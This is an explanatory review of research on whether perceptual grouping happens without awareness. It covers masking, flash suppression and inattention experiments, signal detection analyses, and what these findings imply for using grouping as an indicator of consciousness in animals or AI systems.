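# Perceptual grouping without awareness, and whether grouping can be a marker of consciousness

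## Grouping, awareness and the theory that connects them

Perceptual grouping is the joining of separate elements of an image into larger units. For example, when identical dots are equally spaced across and down in a grid, people see rows about as often as columns. If the dots in each row are moved a little closer together, people see rows. The dots are still separate, and no single dot has the length or direction of a row. Those properties belong to a unit that the viewer's visual system has put together. Researchers disagree about how much of this grouping happens when a person is not aware of the dots at all, and the answer affects what we can conclude from finding grouping in an animal or a machine.

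### Cues and kinds of grouping

Max Wertheimer, a founder of the Berlin school of Gestalt psychology, described the classic grouping cues in 1923. *Traditional and new principles of perceptual grouping* (Brooks, 2015) illustrates proximity with eight dots that form a single line when evenly spaced and four pairs when shifted slightly. Similarity can group dots even when they are evenly spaced. In an example from *Gestalt Perception* (Peterson, 2026), a row of two blue dots and three green ones splits where the colour changes. Common fate groups elements that move together, which is why a leopard that blends into foliage becomes obvious once it walks. Good continuation favours smooth paths, so we see two crossing curves rather than two bent lines that touch at their corners. Collinearity, where segments lie along one straight line, is the simplest case of good continuation. Closure favours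 grouping elements that together enclose an area.

Later researchers added to the list. Elements also tend to group when they lie inside a common boundary or are physically connected. Wagemans, Elder and colleagues (2012), in *A Century of Gestalt Psychology in Visual Perception*, explain connectedness with the example of a paintbrush. Its bristles, metal band and handle differ in colour and texture, but they touch, and pushing one moves the others.

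Each cue holds only if other things are equal, and cues can pull against each other, as when dots lie closest along rows but match in colour down columns. The strength of proximity, at least, has a measured law. In 1961 Tadasu Oyama had people watch a small grid for two minutes and hold down one button while they saw rows and another while they saw columns. The balance followed a power function of the two gaps:

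time seeing columns ÷ time seeing rows = (horizontal gap ÷ vertical gap)^2.89

A horizontal gap 20 per cent wider than the vertical one therefore makes columns last about 1.7 times as long as rows, and a gap twice as wide makes them last more than seven times as long. Wagemans and colleagues compare this with a later study in which people traced the contours of objects in natural images. The distances between neighbouring pieces of the same contour also followed a power law, with an exponent of 2.92. Human grouping by proximity seems to match how the edges of real objects are arranged.

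The word "grouping" covers two processes, and the difference between them matters in much of the experimental literature. Devyatko, Sabary and Kimchi (2019), in *Perceptual organization of line configurations*, distinguish clustering, which determines which elements belong together, from shape formation, which gives the cluster its appearance as a whole. Seeing dots as rows requires clustering, while seeing four L-shaped corners as a square, or as a diamond when they are rotated 45 degrees, also requires shape formation.

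Contour integration links separate line segments into a continuous path. In the standard display, which David Field, Anthony Hayes and Robert Hess devised in 1993, short segments are evenly spaced, so proximity doesn't reveal the path. Most segments point in random directions, but a few line up along a curve, which stands out. If those few are rotated in place to random angles, the curve disappears.

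In figure-ground assignment, a border gives shape to only one side at a time, the figure, while the other side, the ground, appears to continue behind it. In Edgar Rubin's well-known picture, viewers see either a dark vase against a pale background or two pale faces in profile against a dark one. Small, enclosed, convex or symmetrical regions tend to be seen as the figure.

The Kanizsa figure, named after the Italian psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa, combines several of these processes. It consists of three black discs, each missing a wedge, with the notches facing inwards. Most people see a white triangle lying over three complete discs, with edges that run across blank paper and a surface that looks brighter than the page. The edges of the notches have joined across the gaps, the area between them has taken on a shape, and that shape appears as a figure in front of the discs. Experimenters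 like the display because they can make a control image by rotating the discs until the notches no longer line up, which removes the triangle but keeps all the parts.

Grouping also happens at more than one stage of vision. In experiments by Irvin Rock and colleagues, a shadow or a translucent strip covered part of a display, and observers grouped elements by how light or dark the surfaces looked after allowing for the covering. Schulz and Sanocki later flashed the same displays and masked them, which means hiding a brief image by showing another just before or after it. Their observers reported grouping by the raw light reaching the eye. Wagemans and colleagues conclude that provisional groupings probably form at every level of processing, and that the consciously seen one is the last. If they are right, the question of whether grouping needs awareness has no single answer, because some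 groupings form before the one a person sees.

### What "conscious" means here

Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, argued that the word "consciousness" covers at least two different things. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with a pain or a smell. Block admits that he cannot define this kind of consciousness without circularity and can only point to examples. A state is access conscious when its content is available for reasoning, for the rational control of action and for speech. Block treats speech as the least important of the three because he wants chimpanzees to qualify, though he grants that it is often the best practical guide. *Consciousness in the Brain* (2026), a review of current theories, still makes much the same distinction, but notes that researchers have reached no general agreement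 on the terms.

Block's best-known example of experience without access is a person deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. On his reading, the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. Some work, including *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* (2008), rejects the idea that people can have experiences of which they are completely unaware. The dispute matters in the laboratory because button presses and verbal ratings measure access. A participant who reports no rows has failed to gain access to them, but a theory is needed to determine whether the participant also failed to experience them.

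Another distinction, drawn in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* (2004), is between creature consciousness, which belongs to a whole organism, and state consciousness, which belongs to a particular mental state. "System consciousness" is a better name for the first when the system may not be a creature. An awake volunteer who misses a masked pattern is a conscious system with an unconscious state. In nearly all human experiments on grouping, researchers assume that the volunteer is conscious and ask which of the volunteer's representations are conscious.

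### Two directions of traffic in the visual brain

Signals from the retina pass through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1), then spread to areas that specialise in features such as colour and motion (*Behavior in Oblivion*, 2012). This first pass from lower to higher areas is called the feedforward sweep. It is followed by recurrent processing, in which higher areas send signals back to lower ones and neurons within an area exchange signals with each other.

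A display of tilted lines shows why the second kind of traffic might matter for grouping. Short lines fill a screen, all tilted to the right except in a square patch, where they tilt to the left. People see a textured square in front of a textured background, although no outline or difference in brightness marks it. Some V1 neurons respond to a spot about one degree of visual angle across. Swapping the two tilts lets an experimenter put exactly the same lines in that spot whether it falls inside the square or on the background. Victor Lamme, a neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam, recorded from such neurons in monkeys and found the same response in both cases for roughly the first 100 milliseconds. After that, the response was stronger when the spot belonged to the square. Because the lines in the spot were the same, the neuron's later activity must draw on information from elsewhere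 in the image.

Lamme built recurrent processing theory (RPT) on such findings. It holds that recurrent processing in sensory areas makes perception conscious, even without attention, report or any further stage of thought. *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"* (2016) makes the strongest version of this claim, that a system is phenomenally conscious if and only if it feeds information back from later to earlier stages of processing. The paper also reviews Lamme's evidence. When a second stimulus follows the first by about 40 milliseconds, the first still triggers a feedforward sweep, but its recurrent processing is cut short and people do not see it. When each eye receives a different image, say a red face on green and a green face on red, both images trigger a feedforward sweep, but people see only the one that also gets recurrent processing.

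The theory's claim that consciousness requires feedback has wide support. *The Role of Top-Down Modulation in Shaping Sensory Processing Across Brain States* (2019) finds that most neural theories of consciousness treat feedback as a key ingredient, and that researchers commonly take purely feedforward processing to be unconscious, however complex it gets. The paper's example of such complexity is the deep artificial network used in computer vision. The theory's further claim that recurrence in sensory areas is enough for consciousness is much more open to challenge. Global workspace theorists require that the information also become available to many other systems in the brain, and higher-order theorists require a further representation of the perceptual state. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* argues that if a person's reports and ability to discriminate cannot show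 that experience is absent, then recurrent processing is the only sign of the experience it should explain, and it is hard to see what would count as a test of the theory.

Some evidence also counts against the timing that RPT proposes. In *Causal manipulation of feed-forward and recurrent processing differentially affects measures of consciousness* (2020), researchers disturbed activity at the back of the brain with magnetic pulses. They expected late pulses to suppress conscious perception, but found that it depended critically on early activity as well. A defender of RPT can answer that late processing needs early input, so disturbing the input harms both. The researchers accept that this reply is available but doubt that anyone can cleanly separate activity that enables consciousness from activity that constitutes it. The result weakens a simple reading of RPT but does not refute the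 theory.

### Lamme's four stages

Lamme (2020), in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, asks which visual functions still operate as a stimulus becomes harder to see, and sorts the ways of not seeing into ordered levels. Two measures define the lower levels. One is d′, which measures how well people can tell a stimulus from its absence, regardless of any bias towards answering yes or no. A d′ of zero means they are guessing. The other is the person's own rating of how clearly the stimulus appeared.

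| Stage | How a stimulus comes to be there | Functions that Lamme adds at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fully invisible | Anaesthesia, or masking strong enough to bring d′ to zero | Extraction of features such as orientation, colour and motion; categorisation, even of faces |
| 2. Subjectively invisible | Masking, flash suppression or blindsight, with d′ above zero but no reported sight | Interaction between features, as in brightness illusions; some inference |
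| 3. Unattended | An easily visible stimulus missed because attention is elsewhere | Grouping, figure-ground organisation and the rest of perceptual organisation |
| 4. Visible and attended | Ordinary viewing with report | No visual functions; working memory, decision, access, report |

Flash suppression hides an image shown to one eye by flashing changing patterns to the other. People with blindsight have damage to V1 and can guess features of things they deny seeing. Lamme puts most results from masking and suppression at stage 2, because experimenters do not often achieve a d′ of exactly zero.

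Feature extraction survives at every stage, even the lowest, because it runs on fixed feedforward connections. So does a very simple kind of combination that Lamme, following Pieter Roelfsema, calls base grouping. Many single neurons respond to a particular orientation moving in a particular direction, so those two features are already combined. Linking distant elements does not survive at every stage. When the textured square was masked, the brain still responded to the tilt of the lines, but the percept of a figure and the neural signal that goes with it disappeared. That signal reappears at stage 3, when people miss the square only because they are attending to something else, so figure-ground organisation needs at least stage 3. Kanizsa figures are harder to place because Lamme cites experiments in which the illusion survived suppression and others in which it did not. He lists "some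 inference" at stage 2 and the rest at higher stages.

Lamme explains the gap between stages 2 and 3 by proposing that masking disrupts vision itself, whereas inattention leaves vision intact and blocks only what comes after. From this he argues that perceptual organisation is the function that best marks the passage from unconscious to conscious seeing. He concedes that the evidence is correlational and that his short review leaves out exceptions. The argument also depends on where consciousness begins. Lamme places its start below stage 3, which implies that people experience unattended patterns they cannot report, a claim many researchers dispute. If consciousness starts above stage 3 instead, the same data put all of perceptual organisation on the unconscious side.

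Some findings are awkward for Lamme wherever the line is drawn. Kimchi, Devyatko and Sabary (2018), in *Can perceptual grouping unfold in the absence of awareness?*, hid patterns by showing masks before and after them. Patterns grouped by lightness or connectedness still influenced responses to a later target on trials where participants reported the patterns invisible. This is clustering at stage 2, one stage lower than his scheme allows.

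A conscious person's brain can apparently group elements that the person does not report seeing. Yet a widely used list of indicators of consciousness in AI systems includes organised and integrated perceptual representations, an indicator drawn from recurrent processing theory (RPT). If grouping can happen unconsciously in people, it is unclear what its presence in a machine shows about consciousness.

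## How a grouping process is shown to be unconscious

To show that a person grouped elements without being aware of it, an experimenter needs separate evidence that the grouping happened and that the person was unaware of it. The experimenter might flash twelve small crosses, arranged in a square, between two masks, then show a clearly visible square or diamond for the participant to identify by pressing one of two keys. If people answer slightly faster when the crosses formed the same shape as this target, their visual systems must have registered the arrangement, because no single cross is square. This effect is called priming, and the hidden pattern is the prime. Priming is an indirect measure of grouping because the task concerns only the target.

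In a direct measure, researchers ask people about the prime itself. For an objective measure, they have people choose between options, such as square or diamond, and count them as unaware if they do no better than chance. For a subjective measure, they ask people what they experienced and count them as unaware if they report nothing. The two measures can give conflicting results. In 1884 Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow had people compare pressures on a finger, and the participants could tell the pressures apart better than chance while reporting no awareness of a difference. *New methods, old questions* (2025), a review of the field, explains that researchers still interpret such results in opposite ways. Successful guessing is evidence of unconscious perception by the subjective standard, but evidence of awareness by the objective one.

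*Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025) counts processing as unconscious when participants could not report having perceived the relevant content if asked. This tests what Block calls access, so it leaves open whether participants experienced the content.

### Ways of removing awareness

In sandwich masking, the stimulus appears for only a few hundredths of a second, with one pattern just before it and another just after. On Lamme's account, the later mask cuts recurrent processing short. The brief exposure also limits how much information the visual system receives. If a slow kind of grouping fails under masking, the cause may be too little processing time rather than lack of awareness.

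Continuous flash suppression (CFS) works by competition between the eyes. *On the use of continuous flash suppression* (Yang, Brascamp and colleagues, 2014) describes how the flashing patterns can hide a still picture for dozens of seconds, about ten times longer than when two ordinary pictures compete. The suppression takes roughly half a second to reach full strength, so a brief prime may be only weakly suppressed. CFS also weakens fairly early stages of vision. For example, it reduces the aftereffect in which long exposure to tilted lines makes upright lines look tilted the other way. Aftereffects that depend on curvature or on the gender of a face usually disappear. Grouping could therefore fail under CFS simply because the signals from the elements are too weak to group.

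Colour-opponent flicker alternates a picture with its colour reverse at matched brightness, for example red elements on green and then green elements on red. At a high enough rate, people see a uniform yellowish field. Cells early in the visual pathway can still follow the alternation, but the opposite colours cancel over time before people perceive them. The method needs no competing pattern, and the display can stay on for seconds.

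Inattention leaves the early processing of a plainly visible but unexpected stimulus intact. It is less certain whether inattention prevents people from experiencing the stimulus or only from remembering or reporting it. The experimenter can ask about the stimulus only afterwards, and usually only once per person, because the question makes the participant expect it on later trials.

### Why faster emergence is not enough

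In a popular variant of CFS, the picture stays on until the participant sees it, and experimenters measure how long that takes. Upright faces emerge sooner than inverted ones, which led some researchers to conclude that the brain had recognised them as faces while they were still hidden. The same reasoning would apply to a grouped pattern that emerged sooner than a scrambled version.

However, people press the key when they see something. *Unconscious processing under interocular suppression* argues that the response measures conscious processing, which would make it a direct measure of awareness in the two-part design. Gayet, Van der Stigchel and Paffen (2014), in *Breaking continuous flash suppression*, likewise describe the method as a measure of access to awareness. If fragments of a grouped and a scrambled pattern both become visible after exactly three seconds, people may still respond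 sooner to the grouped fragments because they are easier to pick out from the flashing mask. The grouping would then have helped only after suppression had begun to fail. Response times may also differ because people need less evidence before they report one kind of picture, or because the two pictures differ in a basic feature such as contrast.

Many experimenters add a control condition in which the picture fades in among the flashing patterns in the same eye, so the two eyes don't compete. If the advantage disappears in this condition, they attribute it to unconscious processing. But Yang and colleagues note that responses in the control condition are usually faster and vary less, which may leave too little room for a difference to show. *Color Can Shorten Breakthrough Times in Continuous Flash Suppression* adds that participants can easily recognise the control displays as different.

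Two newer studies make the original inference look even weaker. *A new 'CFS tracking' paradigm reveals uniform suppression depth* reports the same depth of suppression regardless of how complex or salient the target was. *Local motion governs visibility and suppression of biological motion* traces the emergence of moving bodies to the local movements in the display. Emergence times can show which patterns reach awareness first, but an experimenter needs another measure to show that grouping came before awareness.

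### Separating sensitivity from caution

A "no" in answer to "did you see anything?" depends partly on what the person saw and partly on how sure they want to be before saying "yes". Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every trial produces some internal evidence, that the evidence is noisy even when nothing is there, and that people answer "yes" when it passes a criterion. H, the hit rate, is the proportion of "yes" answers when the stimulus was present. FA, the false-alarm rate, is the proportion when it was absent. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

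d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence with and without a stimulus. Bias, c, is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means the observer is reluctant to say "yes".

Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, applied these formulas to people who miss things in plain view. In their fifth experiment, participants counted how often white squares bounced off the sides of a box. For three-quarters of them, an orange or green shape also crossed the box for five seconds. The rest saw no extra shape but answered the same question about whether they had noticed something new. These absent trials supply the false-alarm rate, which earlier studies of inattentional blindness had lacked. Of those shown the shape, 71 per cent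 said they had noticed something, as did 7.2 per cent of those shown nothing. A standard correction that guards against infinite values raises the second figure to 0.073:

z(0.71) = 0.55 and z(0.073) = −1.45

d′ = 0.55 − (−1.45) = 2.0

c = −½(0.55 − 1.45) = 0.45

With the same sensitivity and a criterion at the midpoint, people would have said "yes" to about 84 per cent of the shapes, with about 16 per cent false alarms. So some of the people whom a conventional study would have called blind to the shape had evidence of it, but too little for them to say "yes". The calculation cannot show whether evidence below the criterion comes with any experience.

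### What people who noticed nothing could still report

The study included five experiments and more than 25,000 people. In the first three experiments, participants judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a coloured line appeared near the edge of the display for a fifth of a second. The last two used the bouncing squares. After the yes-or-no question, everyone had to choose between two answers about the extra object, guessing if necessary. Because each person had only one critical trial, Nartker and colleagues pooled the answers and calculated d′ as if they came from one "super subject".

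| Experiment | Unexpected object | Choice | d′ of people who denied noticing (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red line | Side | 0.51 (0.16 to 0.85) |
| 2 | Red or blue line | Colour | 0.38 (0.03 to 0.73) |
| 3, only those "highly confident" they had noticed nothing | Red line | Side | 0.34 (0.08 to 0.60) |
| 4 | Black or white shape | Colour | 0.82 (0.61 to 1.04) |
| | | Shape | 0.21 (0.01 to 0.42) |
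| | | Side | 0.07 (−0.08 to 0.22) |
| 5 | Orange or green shape | Colour | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.23) |
| | | Shape | 0.23 (0.13 to 0.33) |
| | | Side | 0.03 (−0.04 to 0.11) |

The large colour effect in experiment 4 is probably inflated, because people tracking white squares tended to guess that a missed object was black and were also more likely to miss black objects. Experiment 5 removed this problem by using two colours that people missed equally often. The remaining effects are reliable but small. A d′ of 0.12 or 0.23 corresponds to roughly 52 or 55 per cent correct, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

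Nartker and colleagues conclude that inattention degrades awareness but does not abolish it. They tentatively treat a deliberate, correct answer about a feature as evidence of conscious perception unless there is good reason to think otherwise. They extend this interpretation to earlier experiments, including Cathleen Moore and Howard Egeth's work on unattended dots, where patterns that people denied noticing still affected their judgements.

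The referees disagreed in reviews that eLife published alongside Nartker and colleagues' paper. One pointed out that in experiment 1, 68 of the 107 people who denied noticing the line chose the correct side and 39 the wrong one. If about 39 of the correct answers were lucky guesses, only 29 people had real information, and reclassifying them as having noticed lowers the rate of blindness from 29 to 21 per cent. On this view, most of those who denied noticing really were blind to the line. Nartker and colleagues reply that this calculation assumes each person either saw the line or did not, whereas they think awareness comes in degrees. The pooled figures fit both accounts, because a group in which a few people know the answer can have the same d′ as one in which many people do slightly better than chance.

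The result for highly confident people should be the most decisive, but it is fragile. The referee noted that 18 of the 204 had also been highly confident about which side the line was on, which suggests that they misread a question, and 14 of those 18 were right. People one step less confident that they had noticed nothing had a d′ of 0.05, indistinguishable from chance. When Nartker and colleagues combined the two groups, d′ was 0.12 and narrowly missed significance. The second referee asked why successful guessing could not be unconscious, as many researchers take it to be in masking experiments. The data do not rule this out. The study gives good reason to distrust a bare "no" as proof of blindness, but a group's above-chance guesses do not establish that its members were aware.

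### Selecting people who seem unaware

Masking rarely keeps every participant at chance on a test of awareness of the primes. Researchers therefore often keep only the participants who scored at or near chance and look for priming among them. This can make priming look unconscious when it isn't, because some participants who were aware of the primes score at chance through bad luck.

Suppose that the average d′ in a group is 0.5 and that the test has a reliability of 0.4, meaning that 40 per cent of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. The best estimate of a person's true sensitivity lies between their own score and the group's average:

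expected true d′ = mean + reliability × (measured d′ − mean)

For someone who scored 0, the expected true d′ is 0.5 + 0.4 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.3. This shift towards the average is called regression to the mean. If all priming is conscious and grows by 20 milliseconds for each unit of true d′, the people labelled unaware will still show about 6 milliseconds of priming on average, which an experimenter could mistake for an unconscious effect. Selecting trials that participants rated as unseen carries the same risk, since ratings contain errors too.

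Measures of awareness often have low reliability. Stockart and colleagues describe a reanalysis of 12 studies that averaged 335 trials for the effect of the hidden stimulus but only 82 for awareness of it. Their paper is by 32 researchers with differing views, who voted on recommendations and kept the ten that at least two-thirds accepted. They ask experimenters to run enough awareness trials, explain why misclassified people or trials could not have produced the result, and also analyse the excluded participants. They also recommend combining objective and subjective measures, ideally on every trial, and adding catch trials with no stimulus to show how often people report seeing something that was not there.

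For subjective reports, most of the group preferred the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which has four ratings, "no experience", "brief glimpse", "almost clear" and "clear". A majority would not count trials rated "brief glimpse" as unaware. The minority replied that a person can glimpse something without experiencing the feature under study, so excluding those trials may hide unconscious processing.

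That disagreement matters for grouping because someone may notice a few crosses without seeing the square they form. Stockart and colleagues recommend that the forced choice concern the feature thought to cause the effect, which here means asking "square or diamond?" rather than "was anything there?" Yang and colleagues prefer a simpler question, because people who fail a hard one may still have seen part of the stimulus. They cite an experiment in which hidden faces caused priming when unawareness meant failing to identify the face, but not when it meant failing to say where the face had appeared. A claim that unseen elements were grouped needs both questions, because the harder one tests whether people were unaware of the shape and the easier one tests whether they were unaware of its parts.

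### Two models of the same grouped patterns

Some newer methods keep all the participants and model the errors instead. *In Search of an Integrative Method to Study Unconscious Processing* (Prieto, Montoro and colleagues, 2025) applied two of these methods to the same data. In two of its four experiments, the primes were large squares or diamonds made of twelve small elements of other shapes, so priming required the elements to form a global shape. In the other two, the small elements were themselves squares or diamonds. Each prime lasted 40 milliseconds between masks, and the second mask began either 40 or 53 milliseconds after the prime appeared. Participants first identified a visible square or diamond while ignoring the primes, then did so again while also reporting each prime's shape and visibility, and finally judged only the primes.

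The older approach was inconclusive. With the shorter interval, people ignoring the global shapes took 517 milliseconds to respond after a matching prime and 526 after a mismatching one. But their d′ for the primes in the final task averaged 0.32, probably above chance, so conscious perception could explain the difference. When participants also had to report the primes, there was no reliable priming on trials they rated as unseen. But the extra task had slowed their responses by about a quarter of a second and may have eliminated a small effect.

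The first of the newer methods, regression, fits a line relating people's priming to their awareness scores and uses it to estimate the priming expected at zero awareness. Ordinary regression has the same problem as selection. In the example above, errors in the awareness scores would flatten the line, so it would predict the same spurious 6 milliseconds of priming at zero awareness. Prieto and colleagues used a Bayesian version that estimates the measurement error in both scores and corrects for it. They found evidence against unconscious priming in all four experiments, with the data about 3.5 to 14 times more likely if there was no unconscious priming than if there was some.

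The lower end of that range is not strong evidence. In the first experiment, the 95 per cent interval for priming at zero awareness lay just above zero. The analysis still favoured no effect because the alternative model allowed for a wide range of effects, most of them much larger than a few milliseconds. Comparison with such a broad alternative counts against small effects. The regression therefore makes substantial unconscious priming unlikely, but is less decisive about a slight effect.

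The second method uses general recognition theory, which extends signal detection theory to more than one dimension. In this model, each prime produces noisy evidence about its shape and, separately, a noisy level of awareness. Researchers fit the model to people's shape choices and visibility ratings together. *Sensitivity vs. awareness curve* describes the resulting curve, which gives sensitivity to shape (d′) at each level of awareness. Awareness counts as low where the internal state is more typical of a blank trial than of a trial with a prime. If d′ is still above zero there, the shape counts as unconsciously processed.

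By this test, Prieto and colleagues found unconscious processing in every experiment. In the low-awareness region, d′ for the global shapes was about 0.25 with the shorter interval and 0.6 with the longer one when participants also responded to the target. It rose to about 1.25 and 1.5, respectively, when they attended only to the primes.

Both results could be correct, because the two methods define unconscious processing differently. The regression tests for priming in people who cannot tell the primes apart, while general recognition theory tests whether people can tell them apart when awareness is low. The regression would treat that ability as a sign of awareness. *New methods, old questions* also warns that the recognition model has many parameters and may fit noise, and that the regression will overstate unconscious effects if its awareness test is too insensitive.

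*New approaches to subliminal perception*, a follow-up by Jimenez and colleagues, compared the methods again on elements grouped into global shapes. When the mask began 40 milliseconds after the prime, the methods again gave conflicting results: the recognition model supported unconscious processing, and the regression gave strong evidence against it. Simulations suggested that the recognition model is not very robust, so its positive result at 40 milliseconds is weak evidence. In a later version of the abstract, Jimenez and colleagues add that the regression's assumptions are also open to debate. But when the mask began 67 milliseconds after the prime, both methods indicated that people had processed the global shape unconsciously. Whether an experiment finds unconscious grouping may therefore depend on a difference of a few hundredths of a second in when the mask begins.

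## Grouping of unattended patterns

In 1992 Arien Mack, Irvin Rock and colleagues tested whether people group plainly visible elements while attending to something else. Observers judged one part of a display while small elements in the background grouped by proximity or similar lightness. When unexpectedly asked about the background, they could not say what pattern the elements had formed. Mack and colleagues concluded that no grouping takes place without attention. This contradicted the usual theory, in which vision first sorts a scene into units and attention then selects among them. However, observers did notice the pattern when the elements in each row or column were physically connected.

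A surprise question is a direct measure, and people can answer it only if they remember the pattern. Even if they can't, the elements may still have grouped and influenced what they saw at the time. To test this, researchers needed an indirect measure that worked while the pattern was on the screen.

### Dots that change how long a line looks

Moore and Egeth (1997), in *Perception without attention*, showed people two horizontal lines on a background of black and white dots and asked which line was longer. On the critical trials the two lines were equal, and the black dots formed two slanting lines that converged. Solid converging lines produce the Ponzo illusion, in which the horizontal line nearer the converging end looks longer. In another experiment the dots formed fins at the ends of the horizontal lines, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion, where a line looks longer if its fins spread outwards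 and shorter if they fold back like arrowheads. People's judgements shifted in the direction of both illusions, but they reported the patterns inaccurately.

A single dot has no slant, so it cannot converge with anything. To produce the illusion, the visual system apparently has to link the black dots, separate them from the white ones and register the direction of the resulting line. The task gave people no reason to attend to the dots, so Moore and Egeth inferred that grouping had occurred without attention.

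Jon Driver and colleagues doubted both parts of this inference. Some visual channels respond only to coarse detail, so they respond to a dense row of dark dots much as they would to a blurred dark bar. The brain could therefore have registered the slant without linking separate dots. The dots were also close to the lines people were judging and had the same colour, so attention to the lines may have spread to the dots. Dominique Lamy and colleagues tested this second possibility by giving the lines and the dots different colours. *Implicit Processing During Inattentional Blindness*, a review by de Pontes Nobre, de Melo and colleagues, reports that the illusion persisted but became weaker. Some of the original effect probably came from attention spreading to the dots.

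The basic finding has held up well. Wood and Simons (2019), in *Processing without noticing in inattentional blindness*, repeated the experiment as a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed the plan before anyone collected data. In online experiments, they tested 260 people with the illusions and 448 with words. Each person in the illusion experiment saw one illusion trial, compared with 16 in the original, but the effect was about the same size.

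Wood and Simons also measured awareness by two criteria. By the lax criterion, people were aware if they said they had noticed a pattern, and 32 per cent did. By the strict criterion, they also had to pick the correct pattern from a set of options, and 16.5 per cent did. The choice of criterion made little difference to how often unaware people showed the illusion. The answer that the illusion predicts was given by 80.7 per cent of those unaware by the strict criterion and 84.2 per cent of those who denied noticing any pattern.

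That last figure is hard to blame on a few people who noticed the pattern and said "no" by mistake. Suppose that each person who denied noticing was either swayed by the pattern, and gave the illusory answer, or was unaffected and guessed. If p is the proportion who were swayed:

p + ½(1 − p) = 0.842, so p = 0.68

About two-thirds of those who denied noticing a pattern must have been influenced by it. If only conscious patterns can produce the illusion, most of the denials were wrong. This is possible, since *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* found that people who deny noticing something can be biased towards "no" and still have some sensitivity to it. But the sensitivity in that study was mostly slight, and the influence here was large.

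Mack and Rock had also reported in 1998 that people who missed an unexpected word could still be primed by it, so that someone who had missed "chart" would be more likely to complete "cha" as "chart". Wood and Simons found no such effect, and only about 1 per cent of their unaware participants produced the missed word. De Pontes Nobre and colleagues point out that Wood and Simons used very rare words and did not measure how often people would choose them without a prime, so they may have missed a small effect. Participants also did the word task after the stimulus had gone, but judged the lines while the dots were present. Even so, the evidence that people group unnoticed dots is now much firmer than the evidence that they read unnoticed words.

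### Changing the background behind a central task

Driver and colleagues introduced a different method in 2001. It measures whether a change in how the background is grouped interferes with a judgement about something else. Kimchi and Razpurker-Apfeld (2004) used it to compare several kinds of grouping, and Charlotte Russell and Driver developed it further in 2005.

On each trial, two displays appeared for 200 milliseconds each, with a 150-millisecond gap between them. Each display had a small chequered square of 12 black and 13 white cells at its centre, and people had to say whether the two squares were the same or different. When the squares differed, the only change was that one black cell had swapped places with one white cell, which made the task hard enough to absorb attention. Coloured dots surrounded the square, and their arrangement either stayed the same or changed, for example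 from columns to rows. Whether the dots changed was independent of whether the square changed, so the dots gave no clue to the right answer.

If people group the dots anyway, they should be quicker or more accurate at saying "same" when the arrangement of the dots stays the same, and "different" when it changes. The colours of the dots always changed between the two displays, from blue and yellow to red and green or the reverse, so colour alone could not explain a difference between the conditions. After the last trial, people answered open questions about whether they had seen anything besides the square, what the background pattern was and which colours it contained.

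The table lists the results alongside those for the line illusions. Unless otherwise noted, the effect in every row after the first is the advantage in saying "same" when the background stayed the same.

| Pattern and grouping cue | Task | Effect of the pattern | Awareness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converging lines or fins, by colour among other dots (Wood and Simons) | Compare two lines | 84.2% of people who denied noticing a pattern gave the illusory answer | 32% noticed a pattern; 16.5% also identified it |
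| Columns or rows, by colour | Compare central squares | 23 ms faster | 0 of 14 reported the pattern |
| Triangle or arrow, by colour among other dots | Same | None | 0 of 14 |
| Square or cross, by colour among other dots | Same | None | 0 of 12 |
| One vertical or horizontal line, by colour among other dots | Same | None | 3 of 12 |
| Triangle or arrow of dots, nothing else in the background | Same | Only "different" answers improved, by 5.3 percentage points | 1 of 14 |
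| Square or cross of dots, nothing else in the background | Same | 30 ms faster, 7 points more accurate | 3 of 12 |
| Square or cross of separate line segments | Same | 69 ms faster, 12 points more accurate | 3 of 12 |
| Triangle or arrow drawn with connected lines | Same | 46 ms faster, 7.5 points more accurate | 13 of 14 |

### What survives inattention

A square made of eight dots influenced people's answers when it was alone in the background, so the visual system can give unattended dots a shape. The square had no detectable influence when its dots had to be picked out by colour from forty others. Many researchers had expected clustering to survive inattention and shape formation to fail, but these results do not fit that division.

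Complexity of shape does not explain the failures either. A single vertical line is as simple as a set of columns, since the viewer needs only its orientation, yet it had no effect when dots of another colour surrounded it. Kimchi and Razpurker-Apfeld propose that the failures come from figure-ground assignment. When red and green dots form alternating columns, both colours belong to the pattern. But when a few red dots form a line among many green ones, the visual system has to treat the red dots as figure and the green dots as ground, which they argue requires attention. Other experiments suggest that figure-ground assignment can happen without attention in some displays, so the proposal can't hold for all displays.

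The quality of the shape mattered too. Squares and crosses have more symmetries than triangles and arrows, and they had a clearer effect when no other dots were present. Kimchi and Razpurker-Apfeld therefore describe a continuum of attentional demands, on which a grouping's position depends on the shape and its surroundings.

Their account is hard to reconcile with the line illusions. Moore and Egeth's railway tracks were formed by black dots among white ones, the kind of pattern that had no effect on comparisons of the central square. Both experiments used displays lasting 200 milliseconds, so exposure time does not explain the difference. The tracks may have received some attention because they lay near the lines. Alternatively, the background-change method may miss some grouping. A change from triangle to arrow can affect the answer only if it is conspicuous enough to interfere with an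 unrelated judgement, whereas slanting tracks directly affect how long a line looks. Irene Razpurker-Apfeld and Hillel Pratt later found electrical brain responses to both simple and complex unattended groupings, although only the simple ones affected behaviour. The blank entries in the table are therefore weak evidence that no grouping took place.

Display time can also matter. Shih-Yu Lo and Su-Ling Yeh replaced the dots of the Ponzo display with small striped patches, so that people had to group them by stripe orientation. De Pontes Nobre and colleagues report that the unnoticed pattern biased line judgements when the display lasted 500 milliseconds, but not when it lasted 200. A grouping that seems to require attention in a brief display may just take longer to form.

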